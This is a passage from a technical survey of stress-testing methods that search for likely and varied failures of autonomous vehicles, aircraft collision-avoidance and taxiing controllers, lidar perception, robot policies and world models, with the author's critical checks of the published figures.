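In August 2026, Parashar, Luo and colleagues from MIT and NVIDIA proposed a method for evaluating two paired systems in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. They call the system that is easier to test the proxy and the one that is harder to test the target, which can be a more detailed simulator or a physical robot. Their method chooses which tests to run on the target while testing is under way.

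Their method trains a model, usually a neural network, on the few tests run on the target so far. In each round, the method selects scenarios unlike those already tested, estimates how badly the target would do in each, keeps those above a chosen level of severity, and runs a varied batch of them on the target. The results improve the model for the next round.

The estimate combines the model's predictions with the proxy's results for nearby scenarios:

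average of (ŷ − β × s) over n scenarios + β × average of s over k other scenarios.

Here ŷ is the model's prediction for the target, s is the proxy's score, and β is a weight that grows with the correlation between the two. If the n scenarios happen to look safer in the proxy than the k others, the formula raises the estimate to compensate. The correction reduces the estimate's variance by at most the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 allows a reduction of up to 25 percent, and a correlation of 0.15 only about 2 percent.

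Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, though most of the gains in their tables are smaller. In a driving task, the proxy replayed recorded traffic, while the target let the car's decisions change what happened next. About 32 percent of the chosen tests were failures, against 27 percent for the strongest competing method and about 22 percent for random sampling. The correlation between proxy and target was only about 0.15, and a version that ignored the proxy did slightly better, with 35 percent failures. In a task that compared real street images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of failures from 14 to 24 percent. This is strong evidence that a proxy helps when it resembles the target closely enough.

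The method can find scenarios in which the system succeeds in the proxy simulator but fails in the target simulator, such as a robot arm that grasps a can in one and misses it in the other. A search that starts from failures in the proxy has no demonstration for such cases. However, the method has no disturbance model, so it cannot rank failures by likelihood, and it chooses a scenario's settings in advance instead of choosing a disturbance at every step.

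The most realistic test used a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. With 30 tests on the real robot, 60 percent of the tests the method chose were failures, compared with 50 percent for a competing method, a difference of about three tests. The most severe failures made up 20 percent of the method's tests and none of the competing method's. These figures are averages over only two repetitions. Many of these failures had little to do with walking. At high speeds, the robot reached the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so a larger area might have prevented them.

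## Finding failures of different kinds and describing them

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and a successful search tends to return that failure repeatedly. Suppose the vehicle in the gust example also fails if it drifts 7 metres to the left. The most likely failure on that side is three gusts of −2.33, with a density about one ninth that of 2, 2, 2. An engineer who asks for the 25 best paths probably won't see it, because many variations on 2, 2, 2 score higher, including 2.1, 2, 1.9 and even 1, 1.5, 3.5. All 25 paths could show a push to the right, and the engineer would not learn that the vehicle can also fail to the left.

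The solvers add to this effect because they concentrate on disturbances that have already given high returns.

Some failures also reveal nothing about the system because the other party caused them. At the pedestrian crossing, a collision counts as a failure even if the car has stopped and the pedestrian walks into it. The likelihood term does not remove such paths, because the pedestrian may only have to keep walking.

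### Counting only failures that are the car's fault

Corso, Du and colleagues tried to solve both problems by changing the reward, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They defined fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. Du and Driggs-Campbell later used the same rules to judge crashes.

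The rules set a safe distance along the road and another across it. If the car responds instantly and the pedestrian is not moving along the road, the safe distance along it is v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is the required braking deceleration. Corso and colleagues set b to 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, which gives 9 metres for a car at 11.1 metres per second. For a pedestrian approaching from the side at 1.4 metres per second, the safe distance across the road is 2 metres.

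A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and the car's duty depends on which of them became too short last. If it was the distance along the road, the car must brake at the demanded rate. If it was the distance across the road, the car must stop any sideways movement but does not have to brake. Any other response is improper. The new reward uses f, the share of time steps at which the car responded improperly:

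- A collision earns 0 if f is above a threshold that the tester sets.
- A run that ends without such a collision earns −α − βf.
- Every earlier step earns −M, the distance of the disturbance from the average, as in the other crossing studies.

The first line narrows the failure event, much as raising the drift threshold from 6 to 8 does in the gust example. The search still looks for a likely failure, but only among failures in which the car did something wrong.

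The second line probably has a misprinted sign. Corso and colleagues assume that runs with more improper driving are closer to a collision, yet the formula as printed subtracts more points as f rises. Even with the opposite sign, f would guide the search less well than a distance does, because it stays at 0 until a collision is imminent.

They trained one neural network with each reward at a crossing with one pedestrian, drew 1,000 runs from each network and examined those that ended in a collision. In the most common collisions with the ordinary reward, the car had done nothing improper. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one, sensor errors made the car keep driving as the pedestrian stepped out in front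 of it, a failure that engineers can work on.

However, the verdict depends on the settings. Corso and colleagues used a response time of zero because their simulated car has no delay, and they advise industrial users to choose the settings with care. Suppose a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second and a pedestrian walking at 0.5 metres per second are heading for the same spot. With a response time of zero, the car's safe distance is 9 metres and the sideways safe distance shrinks to 0.26 metres. The car comes within 9 metres about 0.8 seconds before the collision, and the pedestrian comes within 0.26 metres about 0.5 seconds before it. Because the sideways distance became unsafe last, the car does not have to brake and is not to blame.

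With a response time of half a second, the safe distances grow to 15.5 metres along the road and 1.7 metres across it. The pedestrian now crosses the 1.7-metre limit 3.5 seconds before the collision, well before the car comes within 15.5 metres. The car therefore has to brake, and is to blame if it does not. A filter with the shorter response time would discard this collision, even though a driver who slowed down on seeing the pedestrian would have avoided it.

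Guo and colleagues penalise the other party for improper driving, which discourages reckless behaviour but does not show whether the car under test did anything wrong.

### Rewarding failures unlike earlier ones

To discourage repeats, Corso and colleagues changed the reward for reaching a failure, which had been 0 for every failure. They divide each path into the same number of segments and replace each segment with its average position. The dissimilarity D of two paths is the average distance between their corresponding positions. A new failure with path τ earns

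(γ/μ) × [D(τ, τ₁) + D(τ, τ₂) + … + D(τ, τ_μ)],

where τ₁ to τ_μ are the best failures found so far, up to a number that the tester chooses, and γ is a weight. A failure that nearly repeats the earlier ones earns almost nothing.

In the gust example, suppose the search has already found the gusts 2, 2, 2, which make the vehicle drift to 2, 4 and 6 metres. With γ = 1 and the log density as the step reward, the gusts 1, 2, 3 gain only 0.67 points for differing from that failure. Three leftward gusts of −2.33 gain 8.67, which raises their total from −10.92 to −2.25, higher than that of any failure on the right.

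The weight γ strongly affects which path is best. With γ = 10, the best leftward path has gusts of −10, −6.7 and −3.3, and its density is about 10³⁰ times lower than that of three gusts of −2.33. Recording the drift in decimetres instead of metres would have the same effect as raising γ from 1 to 10.

Corso and colleagues tested the term on two cars, one behind the other, approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. Coming within half a metre counted as a failure. They ran tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for 25 failures.

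| Kind of failure | Ordinary reward | With the dissimilarity term |
|---|---|---|
| The first car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian moves too close to the first car | 25 | 15 |
| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures found with the ordinary reward, the first car stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. Of the 25 found with the dissimilarity term, ten may point to weaknesses in the cars. This is encouraging, but the table evidently comes from one search with each reward, and Corso and colleagues do not report how much less likely the new failures were. The pedestrian still caused most of the failures, because the term does not depend on who is at fault. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

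### Sorting encounters with short rules

When a search returns many failures, someone has to make sense of them. For ACAS X, experts first did this by grouping the encounters by hand. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues automated this step in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017) because, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper, sorting large data sets by hand takes too much time and money. They analysed 10,000 simulated encounters from the stress testing of an ACAS X prototype, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. Each encounter was a record of 77 quantities over 50 seconds, or 3,850 values.

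Their tool is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. An ordinary tree asks about single values, such as whether an aircraft's vertical rate at second 27 is below 2. This works badly for encounters, because the same manoeuvre may happen at second 27 in one and at second 31 in another. The trees that Lee and colleagues built ask about the whole encounter, using phrases such as "at some point" and "for all time". They illustrate the method with this rule:

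F(advisory is active ∧ pilot is responding)

F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and", so the rule holds if the pilot is responding to an active advisory at some moment in the encounter. A group's description combines the answers that lead to it. In the same illustration, one group contains the encounters in which no pilot ever responds to an active advisory and the vertical rate never falls below 2 while an advisory is active.

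A grammar, which is a list of permitted building blocks and the ways to combine them, keeps the rules meaningful. The ACAS X grammar allows a rule to compare a heading with an angle, for example, but not with a speed. A genetic algorithm searches for the best rule for each question. It starts with random rules from the grammar, keeps the better ones, swaps parts between them and replaces other parts at random. The score to minimise is

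w₁ × impurity + w₂ × length of the rule.

The impurity is low if the rule separates collisions from safe encounters, and the length term favours short rules that people can read. The algorithm splits the encounters with the best rule, then repeats the search within each part. Lee and colleagues allowed four splits in a row, which gave 16 groups, six of them mostly near mid-air collisions.

The impurity formula, as printed, can favor a much less useful rule because it doesn't weight the two groups by size. A group's impurity is 2f(1 − f), where f is the share of its encounters that are collisions, and the formula adds the two impurities together (lower is better). A rule that picks out 800 of the 863 collisions along with 200 safe encounters has a total impurity of 0.33, while a rule that picks out two collisions and nothing else has 0.16. Weighting by size, as standard decision trees do,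 would give 0.04 and 0.16 and reverse the order. If the software followed the printed formula, this could explain why one of the six collision groups contained only two encounters.

The trees correctly classified 95.9 percent of the encounters held back from training, but a tree that always answered "no collision" would have been right 91.4 percent of the time. The other averages that Lee and colleagues report imply that their trees recognised about 84 percent of the collisions, and that about 72 percent of the encounters they labelled as collisions were collisions. An ordinary decision tree of the same depth recognised about 65 percent of the collisions. Despite the better fit, the rules were still readable, with 5.4 symbols on average.

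They also tested the method on recordings of eight words in Australian Sign Language, where anyone can compare the rules with videos. One tree separated "same" and "different" from the other six words by whether the left little finger was fully bent.

Designers can respond differently to each group of ACAS X encounters. The group of two contains sudden manoeuvres just before the aircraft pass, a pattern the experts had already identified. Lee and colleagues think no reasonable system could resolve these encounters, so they don't require a change to the software. In another group, the aircraft cross in altitude early on and appear to be moving apart, so ACAS X holds back its advisory. They then manoeuvre towards each other again, and the pilot's delay uses up most of the remaining time. These collisions result from how soon after a crossing the software treats the danger as over, which designers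 can reconsider.

A third group contains altitude crossings during the pilot's delay, another pattern from the manual sorting. This agreement is a good sign, but the trees learn only to separate collisions from safe encounters, so two collisions with different causes can end up in the same group. The size of a group is a poor guide to how common it would be in real flight, because the encounters came from stress testing. Lee and colleagues write that their results informed the development of ACAS X, but they do not name a change that followed.

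NASA has since listed an open-source package, AdaStress, that searches for likely failures and then uses a grammar-based decision tree to look for patterns that explain them.

### Searching for the description itself

A decision tree can describe failures only after they have been collected. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search directly for a description, written as a temporal logic formula. The formula describes the disturbances that lead to failure, whereas falsification tools use temporal logic to state the requirement that the system should meet.

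A genetic algorithm again proposes formulas and improves them. To score a formula, the method draws several sequences of disturbances that satisfy it and runs the simulator on each. The score is the average over these runs, where a run that fails counts as its likelihood and any other run counts as 0. A formula therefore scores well when the sequences that satisfy it are likely and almost always lead to failure.

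Random disturbances would rarely satisfy a strict formula, so Corso and Kochenderfer convert it into limits on the individual disturbances. They choose the loosest limits that guarantee the formula is satisfied and draw everything else from the disturbance model. For the formula "every gust is at least 2", the method would draw each gust from a normal distribution restricted to values of at least 2.

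They tested the method on two driving problems. In one, the car under test turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. At each step, the oncoming vehicle does nothing unusual with probability 0.976. Otherwise, it speeds up or slows down moderately (0.01 each), speeds up or slows down hard (0.001 each), switches its turn signal (0.001) or changes its intention to turn (0.001). The other is the pedestrian crossing problem, with correlated accelerations so that a pedestrian cannot change direction instantly.

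| Situation | Disturbances in the description | Runs that fail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, oncoming vehicle at 10 m/s | It speeds up hard in the first two steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s | It switches its turn signal at the start | 99.4% | Printed as 9.20, which is impossible for a rate |
| Left turn, oncoming vehicle at 29 m/s | It switches its signal or slows hard in the first two steps | 16.4% | 0.18% |
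| Crossing, small sensor errors | The pedestrian's acceleration stays constant and close to zero | 100% | 13% |
| Crossing, large sensor errors | The pedestrian accelerates slightly and the car misjudges their speed | 100% | 8% |

The baseline, importance sampling, does not search for a pattern. The comparison leaves out the simulations used in the search, in which the genetic algorithm kept a population of 1,000 formulas for 30 generations and ran several simulations per formula. Thirty thousand baseline runs of the first left turn would have produced about 240 failures. The table therefore shows how reliably a finished description reproduces a failure, not how many simulations the method needs to find one.

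The baseline at the crossing also looks weak. Corso and Kochenderfer doubled the spread of every disturbance to make failures more common. But the car arrives after 3 seconds, when a pedestrian who keeps walking is half a metre past the centre of the lane. Doubling the spread of the accelerations moves more pedestrians away from that spot, and may well have made collisions rarer. The description also points to a weakness already known from the 2018 crossing study, in which the car ignored pedestrians who had not yet stepped into the road.

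The left turns are more instructive. In the second row, the oncoming vehicle signals a turn but drives straight on, and the car relies on the signal and turns in front of it. A designer could make the car wait until the other vehicle slows down, but the third row suggests that slowing down can be misleading too.

Corso and Kochenderfer give likelihoods of 0.78 for the first row and 0.82 for the second, but these are averages over all the disturbances in a run, most of which are ordinary, so they understate how much the failures differ. The hard acceleration needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.001 each, or one chance in a million, while the misleading signal needs only one. A collision caused by the signal is therefore about a thousand times more likely, which matters when engineers decide what to repair first.

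A description can have a high failure rate and still cover few of the failures. Every run in which all three gusts are at least 2 is a failure, but only about 4 percent of the failing runs fit that description. A designer who protected the vehicle against only those gusts would leave most of the risk in place. The description in the third row has a low failure rate. About five in six runs that fit it end safely, so it leaves out some of what causes the collision.

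*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving (2024)*, a review, uses the term "interpretable safety validation" for methods that generate dangerous behaviour by other road users in a form that people can understand. Testers can use such a description to generate many related failures, and can draw new runs from it after a repair. If the failure rate falls from 97 percent to nearly zero, the repair works for the whole pattern, not just for one recorded path.

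### How to measure variety

Recent studies of diverse failures need a measure of how varied a set of failures is, and the choice of measure affects the result. *The Pursuit of Diversity (2025)* tests reinforcement learning agents for failures such as crashing, falling or missing a goal. The method records how each run unfolds, compresses the records and groups similar ones automatically. It then counts the groups that contain failures and uses entropy to measure how evenly the failures are spread among them.

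Entropy is 0 if all failures belong to one group and highest if the groups are equal in size. For the 25 failures from the two-car crossing, it would be 0 bits with the ordinary reward and 1.36 bits with the dissimilarity term, out of a possible 1.58 for three groups. The result depends on the grouping. The algorithm, K-means, divides the records into a number of groups fixed in advance, so a tester who asks for ten groups can split one kind of failure into several.

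Parashar and colleagues measure coverage by the distances between the scenarios that caused failures, averaged over pairs. This doesn't require sorting failures into groups, but it favours extremes. If scenarios lie on a line from 0 to 1, failures split evenly between the two ends have an average squared distance of 0.5. Failures spread evenly over 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have an average of only 0.28, although they cover four places instead of two. The measure also compares scenarios rather than faults, so it can treat failures on two very different streets as far apart even if the same error in a car's software caused both. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a scenario representation in which distance is meaningful.

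On street images, they compared the full method, which looks for failures that are both varied and likely, with versions that had parts switched off. The comparison shows what is lost by seeking variety.

| Method | Tests that found a failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks only unfamiliar scenarios | 11% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Seeks only likely failures | 32% | 0.48 |

The search for likely failures found the most failures, but they were the least varied. It found severe failures in 1 percent of tests, compared with 3 percent for the full method. A tester who compared the methods only by number of failures would still choose it.

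Some searches keep an archive of different solutions and make new ones from them. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a search should favour the solutions whose offspring are most likely to stay in the archive. On a simulated robot arm and two walking tasks, a moderate preference did no better than choosing at random, and a strong one made the results worse. These tasks did not involve finding failures, so the result only hints that random choice is also hard to beat when searching for failures. Testers of a commercial truck have tried another option, which is to sample failures in proportion to their likelihood.

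## Neural-network controllers and controllers that steer from images

A neural-network controller computes its actions using numerical weights that a training algorithm has adjusted. Engineers cannot tell from the weights how the controller will respond to an unusual input, so they have to rely on tests.

### A pole on a cart

The simplest case is a standard control exercise in which a cart moves along a straight track with a pole hinged on top. A neural network keeps the pole upright by choosing a horizontal force on the cart at each step. Koren and colleagues test this controller in their 2020 summary of the method. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, all starting at zero.

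The system fails if the cart travels too far from its starting point or the pole tilts too far. Koren and colleagues give both limits as symbols, not numbers. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a common version of the exercise, ends a run when the cart is 2.4 units from the centre or the pole is 12 degrees from vertical.

The disturbance is an extra force on the cart at every step. The step reward is the log density of that force under the distribution of natural disturbance forces. A run without a failure loses 10,000 points or more, depending on how far its final state is from the nearest failure. By comparison, a run with a hundred pushes of three standard deviations each would lose only about 540 points for those pushes.

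Unlike the vehicle in the gust example, the cart has a controller that pushes back against the solver's pushes, so the solver has to learn when a push will do the most harm. Measuring closeness to failure only at the end of a run makes this harder to learn, because a run in which the pole tilts 11 degrees at step 40 and the network then recovers gets the same penalty as one in which the pole barely moved. The ACAS X tests avoided this by measuring the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Koren and colleagues present the cart only to show how to set up a problem, and report no results for it.

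### The hardest tasks are not always where agents fail

The controller's own training reward is also a poor guide. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful run of the cart exercise earns the same reward, so the reward does not separate close calls from easy successes. They look for failures by varying only the starting conditions.

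Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, begins with a judgement about which tasks are hardest. A higher starting speed makes the cart's task harder, and more vehicles in traffic make a simulated car's task harder. Lin and colleagues give priority to hard tasks but spread the remaining tests evenly over the range, because earlier work by Eniser and colleagues showed that an agent may succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one.

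Suppose a starting speed can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The untested speed farthest from these is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The next farthest is 0.5, which is 0.2 from both of its neighbours. Finding the farthest point becomes very hard with many quantities to vary, so the method sets one quantity at a time. It favours the ends of each range by default, but the tester can change this priority if the hardest case lies elsewhere. In one exercise, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and the hardest start is in the middle of the valley with no speed.

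Lin and colleagues found that some failures of trained agents formed blocks of neighbouring starting conditions, while others were isolated points. Testers can find a block by judging which conditions are difficult, but they are likely to find the isolated points only by spreading tests evenly. The method used less than half the resources of random testing.

The starting conditions are spread evenly regardless of how often each one occurs, so the method can find a failure without showing whether it is common. Isolated failures are also a problem for adaptive stress testing, because a run that passes close to one may show no sign of danger to guide the solver.

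### An aircraft that steers from a camera

A controller that works from images is much harder to stress test, because the solver could disturb every pixel. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a network that steers a small Cessna 208B aircraft along a taxiway in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second.

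The software crops the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each picture, divides the rest into 128 boxes and averages the brightest pixels in each, which leaves a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. It then shifts the brightness so that every image averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network uses this image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, d, and its heading error, θ. The rudder command is 0.015d + 0.008θ.

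The network did well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations at different times of day and under four kinds of cloud, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off centre and 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, it was on average 0.29 metres from the centre line and never more than about a metre away.

Even a 128-pixel image allows too many disturbances to search. If each pixel could only become slightly lighter or darker, there would be 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸, possible disturbances at every step. Julian and colleagues reduce the choice to one number, δ, the largest change allowed in any pixel. A separate program finds the disturbance within that limit that moves the rudder command furthest in a chosen direction.

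The program is Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks. Given a limit δ on the change to each pixel, it either proves that no allowed change can move the output by ε or more, or returns an altered image that does. Julian and colleagues test ten values of ε at once, keep the largest that is possible, and repeat over a narrower range until they know the largest possible change to within 0.003 of a rudder command. The adaptive stress testing solver only has to choose δ and a direction, left or right, at each step.

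The aircraft fails if it drifts more than 10 metres from the centre line before it has travelled 200 metres. In the simplest version, the solver chooses at each step between the strongest push to the left and the strongest push to the right. The search found no failure with δ at 0.027 or below, but found one at 0.028.

At a δ of 0.04, pushing the same way at every step sends the aircraft off the left side of the taxiway. At 0.035, a constant push does not make it leave the taxiway, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right, then sharply left and off the taxiway. With six choices per step, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centre line until it left the taxiway. A tester who tried only the strongest constant push would have concluded that the controller could withstand a δ of 0.035.

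In the failing paths, the aircraft crossed the centre line in the gap between two painted dashes, where the same δ had a much larger effect on the rudder. To check this, Julian and colleagues replayed the policy from different starting points along the taxiway, and only the paths that crossed in a gap reached the edge. The disturbances also darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges, which suggests that the network relies on those lines.

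### What a likelihood means for an image

The likelihood of a disturbance δ is a normal density with mean 0, so smaller changes count as more likely. The published scores match a standard deviation of 0.01 if δ is measured in standard deviations, but the printed formula measures δ in pixel brightness. The choice of unit matters because the failures differ in length. The table gives five paths from the tree search. Its last column removes the constant that every step adds, which has the same effect as extending all the paths to the same length with undisturbed images.

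| Largest δ | Choices per step | Steps to failure | Published log-likelihood | Formula as printed | Constant removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 2 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −101.9 |
| 0.029 | 2 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −100.9 |
| 0.035 | 2 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −128.6 |
| 0.040 | 2 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −88.0 |
| 0.035 | 6 | 46 | −249.5 | −37.7 | −207.3 |

The 26-step failure would be the most likely by a wide margin under the printed formula, but the 11-step failure ranks first in both the published scores and the fairer comparison in the last column.

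The last row also shows that the search did not find the most likely failure. The six choices include the full push of 0.035 in both directions, so the solver could have used the 21-step path in the third row, which scores about 100 points better. Julian and colleagues explain that weak disturbances rarely lead to a failure, so adding them makes the search harder. Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the return of each choice, did better with six choices, finding a failure that scored −166.7, but it took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for the tree search.

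A larger problem is that δ specifies only the size of the largest pixel change, and images with the same δ can differ greatly in likelihood. Suppose each of the 128 pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, as it might with ordinary camera noise. The largest change in a typical image would then be about 0.028, so a δ of that size would be unremarkable. The model gives such an image the same likelihood as one in which every pixel moves by the full 0.028 in the harmful direction, although the second image's density under this noise would be about 10¹⁹⁰ times lower.

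For comparison, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with 5,000 random disturbances per step, used whichever moved the rudder most, and set the limit at 0.035. The aircraft never went more than 5 metres off centre. Their method looks for the worst disturbance within each image and the most likely sequence of disturbance sizes over time. Its results are good evidence of where the network is fragile, but almost no evidence of how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

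Real disturbances can also change a few pixels a great deal. Julian and colleagues mention skid marks, puddles and spots of paint, all of which are ruled out by a small limit on the change to each pixel. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studies the same aircraft using a network that generates runway images, and tries to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway for the images this network can produce. Any proof applies to real runways only to the extent that the generator covers them, but the images are at least meant to look like ones a camera could take.

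Julian and colleagues did not retrain their controller, and left improving its robustness to future work. The best evidence on retraining comes from *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a separate study of a taxiing network supplied by Boeing. The researchers did not know which images Boeing had used for training. They searched over conditions such as the aircraft's starting position and orientation, and used the failures to choose new training images. They kept the number of images and the training settings the same, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images. Retraining removed several of the failures and improved the taxiing overall. It may not help as much against pixel disturbances, because a solver can search for new ones that make the retrained network fail.

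### Lidar in the rain

Disturbances caused by weather have a firmer physical basis. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested the software that a driverless car uses to interpret lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software detects the vehicles in each scan, links the detections into tracks, and predicts where each vehicle will go. A small error in detection can grow in the later stages, so testing each stage alone is not enough.

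Delecki and colleagues tested a system that estimates what is happening but does not drive, so they replayed recorded 20-second scenes from a public data set and disturbed only the lidar points. A failure occurs when the estimate is badly wrong, for example when the position of a tracked vehicle is off by more than 2 metres, the software loses track of it, or its predicted final position is off by more than 15 metres. The solver was the tree search over seeds from the ACAS X work.

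In a first experiment, each lidar point on one vehicle could vanish with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The search found a failure in which 15 points vanished in the third scan and none before it. The software then misjudged the vehicle as facing almost the opposite way and predicted that it would drive in the wrong direction. An existing attack called Iterative Salience Occlusion, which removes the points a detector relies on most, removed 112 points, and the software never detected the vehicle.

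Under this model, each extra lost point makes a disturbance nine times less likely, so the search favours disturbances that lose the fewest points. As with the noise-free paths at the pedestrian crossing, the disturbance it finds is likely but not typical. If the vehicle had 50 points, only about one scan in 200 would lose none of them.

For the main experiment, Delecki and colleagues used a physics-based simulation of rain, which removes some points, adds errors to distances and creates false points where the laser reflects off drops. They ran up to 2,000 iterations on each of 123 scenes recorded in clear weather, and did not count failures that also occurred without rain. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

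| Method | Heavy rain (20 to 40 mm per hour) | Lighter rain (5 to 15 mm per hour) | Lighter rain, prediction failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Random search | 25.1% | 22.1% | 21.9% |

In heavy rain, the search clearly outperformed random search, finding failures in about 63 scenes compared with about 31. In lighter rain, the differences were only 12 and 9 scenes. Random search took 60 minutes per scene and the other search took 90, so random search could have run 50% more simulations in the same time.

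The occlusion attack found failures in 69.1 percent of scenes, but none in prediction, because the software cannot predict the path of a vehicle it has not detected. Delecki and colleagues argue that the attack's disturbances are too aggressive to be realistic. In their table, vehicles lose an average of 8.1 percent of their points under the attack and 0.04 percent under the search in heavy rain, a 200-fold difference. The 0.04 is probably a fraction, meaning 4 percent, because a car would need about 2,500 points for a single point to make up 0.04 percent, and the same rain altered about 4 percent of the points in the whole scan. If so, the attack removed only about twice as large a share as the search.

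In one failure, the car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left starts to drive straight on. With simulated rain, the software predicts that this vehicle will turn into the car's lane. Delecki and colleagues note that such an error could make the car brake hard for no reason. Since the scenes are recordings, the test cannot show whether the car would brake.

The rain model gives the probability of each pattern of lost and false points at a given rainfall rate. The search also chooses the rate from a short list, but the likelihood leaves out how often it rains that hard. Weather records could supply that frequency, and the search would then have to weigh a rare downpour against an unlikely pattern in ordinary rain.

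### Planners built on language models

Chakraborty and colleagues search for failures of language-model planners by changing the sensor information in a prompt and by rephrasing the prompt without changing its meaning. Engineers can give sensor errors defensible probabilities by measuring how often a sensor fails and how large its errors are. Phrasing usually has no such probability, because if engineers write the prompt, its wording is a design choice that stays the same on every trip. A failure caused by rewording still shows that the planner is fragile, and it may help engineers choose a better prompt. If passengers type their own instructions, engineers could use records of real requests to estimate how often different phrasings occur.

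Language models add another source of chance. They normally generate text by drawing one word or part of a word at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a safe plan in one run and one that causes a crash in the next. Testers can fix these draws to make the system deterministic, as AST requires, or they could let the solver choose the draws as disturbances. The model computes an exact probability for each draw, but a company that sells access to the model may not disclose it.

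### Learned robot policies

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Testers usually evaluate them on fixed sets of randomly chosen scenes. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, instead train a second model on earlier test results and use it to pick scenes that are both risky and unlike those already tried. Across four models, they found up to 29.7 percent more failures than the methods they compared it with, and a wider variety of them. However, neither risk nor variety measures how often a robot would meet such a scene.

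Camera faults are easier to assign a probability because they are physical events that a manufacturer can count. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compares a camera that goes dark with one that keeps sending the last image from before the fault while the robot continues to move. It tests two models, π0.5 and GR00T, which control a simulated arm at 20 Hz. Each run lasts at most 11 to 15 seconds, depending on the type of task. Each condition has 450 runs, enough to measure a success rate near 50 percent to within about 5 percentage points.

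The testers choose the type of fault in advance, and in some tests the fault begins with the first image. An AST solver could instead decide when it begins. If a camera froze once in 1,000 hours of use, the chance of a freeze during a 15-second task would be about one in 240,000, whatever the robot was doing. A freeze would be almost equally likely at any moment, so the solver could search for the most harmful moment with little loss of likelihood. Engineers would still need the rate to compare frozen cameras with other causes of failure.

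### World models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. Robots can use one to compare plans, and testers can use one in place of a simulator. *StressDream* (2026) describes a method that steers a video world model towards pessimistic predictions, so that the same robot movements lead to worse task outcomes in the generated videos.

The method sometimes predicts failure for recorded movements that succeeded. Many of these were risky and may have succeeded only by chance, so these predictions are not necessarily wrong. A method that always predicted failure would also catch every real failure, so it matters that some movements still succeed in the pessimistic videos. The method does not measure how far the steering moves the predictions from what the model would normally predict. A likelihood term would measure this, but only according to the world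 model, which can be wrong.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, search for starting conditions and actions that the environment permits but that lead to large errors in a world model's predictions. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and there are 12,016 possible inputs to search. With 64 tests per search, their method found an input whose error exceeded a set threshold in 54.7 percent of searches, compared with 40.6 percent for a standard optimiser and 10.9 percent for random choice. The advantage over random choice is clear, but the difference from the optimiser could be chance (p = 0.061). The result for random choice implies that only about 20 of the inputs, or perhaps 10 to 45, exceeded the threshold.

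Shi and colleagues also check each failure after the search. They score an input by the average of the four largest errors in eight runs, so a few unlucky runs can make an input look bad. To test for this, they repeat the selected inputs with new random seeds. In a separate check, they change one setting at a time by one step. The average error around the worst inputs was 1.25, compared with at most 0.61 around inputs chosen for comparison.

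The second check would also be useful for AST. Lipkis and Agogino objected that the density of a single failing path ignores the region around it, and a failure that survives small changes is likely to occupy a larger region. The check does not show how often a robot enters that region. Shi and colleagues write that "validity does not imply prevalence" and do not estimate how frequent the failures are. Testers with recordings of a robot at work could count how often its starting conditions come close to the failing ones.

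## Flight management software that predicts an aircraft's path

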